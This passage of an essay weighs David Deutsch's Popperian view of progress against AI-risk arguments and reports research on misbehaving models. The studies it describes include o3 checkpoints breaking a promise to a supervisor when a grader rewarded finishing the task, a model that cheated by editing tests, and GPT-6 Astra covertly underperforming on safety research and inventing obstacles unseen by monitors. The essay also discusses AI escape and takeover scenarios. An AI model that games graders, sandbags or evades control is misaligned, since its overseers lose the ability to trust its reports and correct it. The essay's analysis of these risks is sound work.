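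Deutsch might accept more of this comparison than Häggström expects. According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, he considers most parenting norms immoral because they give parents power over their children. Deutsch's essay compares building an AGI that cannot help playing chess to raising a child without the mental capacity to choose a path in life. This suggests a distinction between teaching honesty to a child, who can later reject it, and making honesty permanent in an AGI.

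Häggström's comparison therefore shows that giving a mind values does not enslave it, but not that developers may make those values permanent. Many people would still accept this for a few values. If parents could make a child unable to enjoy torture, few of us would say they had wronged the child.

### What reward training teaches

Deutsch applies none of this to present-day AI, which he thinks nobody can oppress. He told Walker that making such systems safe is an engineering matter, as it is with driverless cars. The public debates a standard, such as killing a tenth as many people as human drivers do, and then engineers meet it. But a system that learns from rewards may learn to satisfy whoever checks the standard instead of achieving the standard's purpose.

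Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in language models. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. An automated grader scores a model's answers, and the team studied how far the model's actions depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They call this dependence reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Simply telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well, since the model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test.

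The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded a certain way of writing code while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted and never how AI models behaved, so that the models could not simply copy an example. The researchers then measured:

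grader gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it) − (rate when the grader rewards the opposite)

The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader against the other party and negative when it follows the other party.

They applied the method to checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

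| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It largely stopped breaking its promise when the documents stated that the grader rewarded honesty.

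The same pattern appeared in a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator. The gap in favour of the grader also grew during training on questions of coding style, while conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. That model's average gap on one style question was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

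All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The run left out safety training, so it does not show how the released o3 would behave. Training on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. In December 2026, vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their own documents to work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may mean only that the method failed. The Olmo result is therefore weak evidence against their finding about o3, but a good reason not to assume that reward training always has this effect.

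The o3 results support one of Deutsch's suspicions. He wrote that in societies held together by punishment and reward, everyone came to share the aspiration to avoid the punishments and get the rewards. The late checkpoint's honesty also seems to have depended on rewards. But the model followed one authority instead of another. It did not behave like a creative mind outgrowing its orders, and nothing in the results suggests that it wanted freedom.

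Developers can therefore lose control of what a system pursues long before it is a person by Deutsch's standard, and giving it rights would not obviously help. Deutsch also offers no test for when a system becomes a person. He expects people to recognize an AGI when they see one, but that gives little guidance to a developer who has to decide when to stop controlling a system and start negotiating with it.

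### Probability and bold theories

The Popperian case against p(doom) begins with a point about theories. Popper noticed that the more a theory says, the less probable it is, because every added claim is another way to be wrong. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of rain in Oxford tomorrow and, if it rains, a 50 per cent chance that it starts before noon. The probability of rain that starts before noon is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. This more specific forecast is more useful and easier to refute, but only half as probable as the forecast of rain. "Either it will rain or it won't" has a probability of 100 per cent but is useless. Popper concluded that scientists should propose highly informative theories and then try to refute them, rather than look for the most probable ones.

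Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, reply that a bold theory can become probable by passing a risky test. They use Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a theory T after someone observes E:

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E)

If a theory T starts with a probability of 1 per cent and implies an observation that had only a 5 per cent chance overall, making that observation raises T's probability to 20 per cent. A Popperian will ask where the original 1 per cent came from. Deutsch adds in his essay that updating can only choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them, and cannot produce a new one. These are good reasons to deny that probability measures the merit of a theory.

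They are much weaker against p(doom), because extinction is an event, not an explanation. "AI will kill everyone somehow" is a poor theory because it doesn't say how, but its vagueness makes it more probable than any detailed story. Popper's inequality counts against the detailed stories. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance. But several different stories could end in disaster, and the chance that at least one comes true is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one. A good outcome may also need several things to go right.

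### Any number above zero

Deutsch told Walker that anyone who answers the p(doom) question has already lost the argument. To a Bayesian, an answer of zero means that no evidence could change your mind. But if you say one in a million, the other person can reply that this is far too high for the end of civilisation, so you must accept any sacrifice to prevent it. Deutsch thinks you are then both arguing about what is in your head, which has nothing to do with what will happen. He would rather discuss what a particular kind of machine would do if somebody built it.

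He is right about arguments that treat extinction as infinitely bad. One millionth of infinity is still infinite, so the size of the probability stops mattering. The calculation then gives no guidance, because a ban on AI might also have a tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by preventing a cure for a plague.

But this problem comes from treating the loss as infinite, not from assigning it a probability. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a serious but limited effort. Deutsch's complaint is stronger against people who also count everyone who might live in the future, since their totals can be large enough to outweigh every other concern.

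### Forecasters' records

Pinker defended numerical forecasts as a kind of "cognitive hygiene", because someone who has to bet on a prediction has less reason to tell a dramatic story and more reason to look up how often similar things have happened. He cited research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, in which people who assigned numbers and adjusted them as news came in regularly made better predictions than pundits who had big theories. But Pinker also conceded that, in cases of "spectacular ignorance", people may in effect be picking numbers at random. Deutsch said that successful bettors profit from knowing something others don't, not from the strength of their feelings.

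The same dispute took up much of a 2024 podcast debate between Liron Shapira, a software engineer who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, and two Popperians, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg. Chugg declined to give a p(doom) because his answer would vary from day to day and he would not defend it. Masrani put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. Both accept probabilities for asteroid impacts because astronomers have counted asteroids and can calculate their paths.

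They objected to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Ord reached that figure by combining risks that scientists can estimate from physical records with guesses, such as one in ten for AI. Masrani was willing to rate the strength of a belief from one to ten, but not to call the rating a probability, because people would then compare it with figures based on data.

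Shapira replied that forecasters can do well without a long run of similar cases. On one prediction market, where people bet on future events, about 68 per cent of the events priced at 70 per cent had happened, a close match that forecasters call good calibration. The questions included one-off events such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine.

Masrani accepted that people can make good forecasts up to about a year ahead on some questions, and Shapira treated this as a major concession. Such forecasts show that numerical odds can be informative even about events with no neat statistical record. But calibration alone is a modest achievement, because someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated yet can't predict how the next toss will land.

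Chugg therefore turned to the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Chugg put the best forecasters' typical score at about 0.2, which a calibrated forecaster would get by being about 72 per cent sure of every answer. This is better than guessing, but scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

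None of these records covers human extinction. Masrani noted that Tetlock considers it futile to forecast politics more than ten years ahead. Shapira conceded that a market cannot price extinction properly, because nobody could collect the winnings. Critics can check forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by the end of the year. A good record on such forecasts is a reason to listen to the forecaster, but it is not enough to judge how far to trust the same person's p(doom).

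### Deciding without a reliable number

People still have to decide what to do. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above one in a thousand. Nobody has to know whether the chance is 2 or 20 per cent, because both are well above that threshold. A government that refuses to estimate the chance must still decide whether to buy the measure, and if it declines because of the cost, it has acted as if the chance were below the threshold.

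Shapira made a similar point by offering a bet of $10 against $1,000 on either side of the coming US presidential election, which Chugg said he would take. Shapira thought this showed that Chugg was estimating odds, but Masrani said that anyone can recognise a good bet without writing down made-up numbers and multiplying them.

Masrani is right when the choice is that easy. A developer also doesn't need a p(doom) to decide that a model which breaks most of its promises should not work unsupervised. An explanation of what could go wrong is enough, and it also suggests what to fix. Numbers become more useful when a precaution is expensive and informed people disagree about the danger. Popperians have their own reason to want numbers in such cases. Someone who only ever says "very unlikely" can never be shown to be wrong, but critics can check whether the things a forecaster calls 2 per cent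 likely happen about one time in fifty.

Refusing to give a number doesn't make the risk small. When Masrani compares AI doom to the Rapture, he judges the danger negligible, and he needs an argument for that just as Shapira needs one for the opposite view. Deutsch's uranium example makes it harder for either of them to be confident, because if nobody in 1900 could have foreseen nuclear power, nobody could have foreseen nuclear weapons either.

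## Can error correction protect against a fatal error?

Deutsch thinks problems are soluble but that nobody can foresee what they will be, as the writer Sam Harris noted in their conversation, *Surviving the Cosmos*. Deutsch concludes that people should prepare for unknown dangers by increasing their knowledge and wealth as fast as they can. A government can stockpile vaccine against a known virus, but preparing for an unknown one requires biologists who can identify it and factories that can switch to a new product.

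In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues against the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid whatever they cannot show to be safe. Nobody can be sure that present knowledge has no dangerous gaps, or that present wealth would cover an unforeseen disaster. He argues that a cautious person should therefore favour innovation, which would always have helped in the past. The argument works well for dangers that arrive whether or not anyone innovates, such as asteroids, but less well for dangers that come from the innovation itself.

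### Safer than our ancestors

Deutsch told Patel that people have been getting safer throughout the history of civilisation. Plagues once killed a third or more of the population and could have killed everyone. He said an asteroid ten kilometres across would have ended humanity at any time in the past two million years, but would now only lead to higher taxes.

He is probably too optimistic about the asteroid. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres wide by crashing a spacecraft into it, but an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have about 240,000 times the volume. Still, people with telescopes and rockets can at least try to prevent an impact.

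A bigger weakness is that natural dangers were probably never very large. Our species has lasted about 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers had posed a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been only about 5 per cent. Only survivors can do this calculation, so it may make the past look safer than it was. But if the natural risk was no more than one in a thousand per century, removing all of it would not make up for a new technology that added a 1 per cent risk per century.

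Deutsch accepts that humanity could go extinct. He told Patel that denying this would contradict the universality of the human mind, because people are free to make wrong choices, including enough of them to destroy themselves. He doubted that existing weapons could end civilisation, even if someone used them all on purpose. He thought there would be vast suffering, but that the survivors would resolve never to do it again. That would be a form of error correction, but it depends on some people surviving.

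Patel also asked about gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Deutsch did not want to stop research just because it might discover something new. But he thought it might be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure first, and he described choosing the order in which to seek knowledge as a scheduling problem. When Patel asked whether the dangerous work could be forbidden in the meantime, Deutsch said this would be reasonable in principle. But he was suspicious of making every laboratory stop and meet one criterion, because he expected it to be the wrong one.

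Someone who wants developers to stop training more powerful AI systems until alignment research catches up is also making a proposal about scheduling. Given this concession, Deutsch could still argue that the pause is unnecessary or badly designed, but not that it goes against the growth of knowledge.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck, not by careful policy.

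Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret, and sooner or later someone else would have worked it out. Most people would never destroy a city, but a few hundred who were willing could have ruined civilisation without coordinating.

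Energy costs alone do not rule out a cheap bomb. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one, and a warning about a planet-wide fire would have sounded absurd. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once their chemists learned how to start such a fire, it could spread across the planet.

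Two calculations from the early nuclear age show that the harm a mistake does can depend on which calculation it is in. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 they calculated that a bomb in the Castle Bravo test would yield about 6 megatonnes. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but physicists were able to learn from the result that the isotope did contribute. A mistake of that kind in the earlier calculation would have left nobody alive to correct it.

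Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from some disasters on that scale. He says it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not say that it is true.

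Deutsch told Patel that he does not think the urn works like this, because every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones left. A society with better vaccines can survive a virus that would have destroyed an earlier society. He added that this is not a law of nature and that the next ball could be black, but he thinks every argument that it will be black is fallacious.

Nielsen gives a reason to take the reply seriously. He once thought that the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology determined whether easy recipes for catastrophe exist. He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends on which antibodies people's immune systems can make. So knowledge can make a catastrophic technology safe, but it can also do the reverse. Bostrom points out that cheaper ways of enriching uranium would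 make nuclear weapons easier to build. He wants researchers to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which is close to what Deutsch calls scheduling.

### Three versions of the urn

Some arithmetic shows what Deutsch's reply needs. Suppose first that every draw carries a 1 per cent risk of ending civilisation, whatever people have drawn before. The chance of surviving 100 draws is then

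0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1 per cent. However small a constant risk is, a civilisation that keeps drawing will almost certainly meet the black ball in the end.

Now suppose, as Deutsch does, that each draw makes the next one safer, and that it cuts the risk by a tenth. The risks add up to a finite total even if the draws never stop:

1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + ... = 10%

Multiplying the chances of surviving each draw gives about a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Deutsch's reply can therefore show that unlimited progress need not end in ruin, but only if the risk per draw keeps falling towards zero. If it levels off at one in a thousand, the chance of surviving the next thousand draws is again about 37 per cent.

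In the third version, most draws behave as Deutsch expects, but one technology brings a new risk, q, that earlier inventions do not reduce. The chance of survival then cannot exceed 1 − q, however safe everything else has become. If q is 20 per cent and the other draws leave a 90 per cent chance of survival, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Nobody knows the right numbers for the real world. A long record of growing safety is compatible with all three versions, because even under the first a civilisation will often go a long time without a disaster.

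### Protection that nobody can undo

Bostrom thinks that general protection against black balls that anyone could use would require extremely effective surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software scans for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. He admits that a government could use such a system to impose totalitarian rule, and he leaves open whether it would be worth the risk.

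Popperians have good reason to object to the system, because it would help the people who run it stop anyone from removing them, even if they were mistaken or corrupt. The description of Brett Hall's podcast episode *Ep 261 Objective Morality II* gives Deutsch's moral rule as "Do not destroy the means of error correction." A permanent world tyranny would break this rule, but extinction would break it more thoroughly. Deutsch's own rule therefore gives the risk of extinction special importance, and his followers cannot treat it as one more problem to deal with when it comes.

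### The first critical try

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot approach existential risks by trial and error, because nobody gets to learn from the error. Deutsch recognises the same difficulty in personal life. He told Patel that he distrusts advice to put a distant goal ahead of short-term ones, because a person may take fifty years to find out that the distant goal was wrong, and by then it is too late to change course.

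Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to AI in a long list of dangers he published in 2022. He wrote that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI system could destroy or permanently disempower humanity if it were misaligned. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, but he feared that this knowledge would come too late. His view is compatible with Deutsch's principle of optimism, which says only that no law of nature forbids success.

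*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) explains the point at length ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics extremely well, all of which helped the probe get as far as it did. But no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

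Another of his examples bears even more directly on Deutsch's view. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander had planned for mistakes by designing it to receive new software by radio. In 1982, after six years on Mars, its battery was failing, so they sent an update to manage it better. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut off the radio contact they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained it.

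Yudkowsky thinks AI is harder than either case because researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then have to apply what they learn to systems that are strong enough. A weak system that reasons correctly will see that it cannot win a conflict with people, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. He compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The late o3 checkpoint is a small example of good behaviour that depends on circumstances, since it kept its promises mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

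Yudkowsky's space probe examples do not show how large the difference will be for AI. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for years although nobody could repair it on Mars, so people sometimes succeed when they have only one attempt. A commenter on the essay similarly complained that historical analogies cannot settle the dispute, because both sides already accept that earlier experiments teach something and disagree about how much of it will carry over. Yudkowsky can answer that engineers should expect little to carry over when they understand a system poorly, and that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood valves.

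### What developers can learn beforehand

The safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that there is a first critical try but thought Yudkowsky often slid from this to claiming that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier failures. (Yudkowsky denies ever claiming this.) Researchers can build small models that show a particular failure, and they can try to read a network's internal workings and see how far their attempts fall short. In Christiano's view they can also study deception early, and solving it would let them go on to study other problems that they might otherwise never notice.

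He also doubted that AI systems would go from safe to deadly in a single leap. Developers train models continuously as their abilities grow, and he expected AI to become useful for alignment research well before it became catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky replies that gradual change does not guarantee enough time. German battalions entered France one after another in 1940, but the French could not rebuild their defences between the first and the last.

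Christiano is optimistic about the science but pessimistic about institutions. People usually fix technical problems because failures force them to, but he thought companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Developers might see many warnings and carry on anyway. This is a problem for Deutsch too, since finding an error does no good unless somebody acts on it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked when a first critical try would exist. He noted that people cannot learn from any existential catastrophe by suffering it, but that this is no cause for alarm if the risk is tiny. Someone drinking from a new bottle of water, for example, gets only one chance to be wrong about whether it contains a deadly poison. AI is different because failure may be likely. He linked the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability of AI systems to kill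 or disempower all humans if they try, and he distinguished four kinds of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from others | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs act together | Stop AIs from coordinating, and depend less on AIs to guard other AIs |
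| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately within a short period | Very hard, since cutting communication between AIs is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately over a long period | Notice and reverse each attempt before the next |

People have the best chance to correct errors in the last case. If one AI escapes its developers' control and another does so six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then. They have much less chance of doing so if a war or another crisis gives many systems an opportunity to escape in the same week. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, and he considers this plausible. But the obvious way to do it is to use other powerful AIs as guards, and those guards could then be able to take over together.

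His analysis also shows how the critical try could happen without a dramatic launch. Companies and armies might hand over work to AI systems for years without anyone noticing when people lost the ability to take it back. On this account, error correction partly means keeping that ability for as long as possible.

### Finding errors in today's systems

Three studies from 2026 test whether people, or AI systems working for them, can find and fix failures now. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they targeted in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

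This is Popper's conjecture and criticism at high speed, and it supports Christiano's expectation that AI would help with alignment before it became too dangerous to use. But someone had already identified each failure and found a way to score it, so the agents could quickly tell whether an idea had worked. Small models also pose little threat, and the results may not carry over to models that can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

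Where there is no score, a researcher has to judge which ideas are worth trying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models do this in *TASTE*, a test in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would average 50 per cent, often varying by about five points either way, so the best model was not far above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

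The test is small, and experts' preferences do not prove that a proposal would succeed. A model with unusual but excellent judgement would score badly. Still, Christiano had argued that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it, and these results suggest that this may not hold for choosing between untried ideas. Newer models did not acquire the skill as they improved at other things.

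OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a more troubling failure, in which a model did worse on tasks presented as safety research and did not say so. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, so OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks presented as either safety or capabilities research. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

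The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The result therefore does not show that the model wanted to sabotage safety research in general, and it covers only some kinds of task.

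OpenAI did catch the problem without a catastrophe happening first. People noticed odd behaviour, proposed an explanation and designed a comparison that could have refuted it, much as Popper recommended. But the automated monitors meant to catch such behaviour mostly missed it. Like the Viking update, the fault affected part of the system that people rely on to correct other faults. The comparison also worked because OpenAI could see how well the model did on equivalent tasks. On an unsolved alignment problem, developers have no such standard and could easily mistake a model's poor effort for evidence that the problem is hard.
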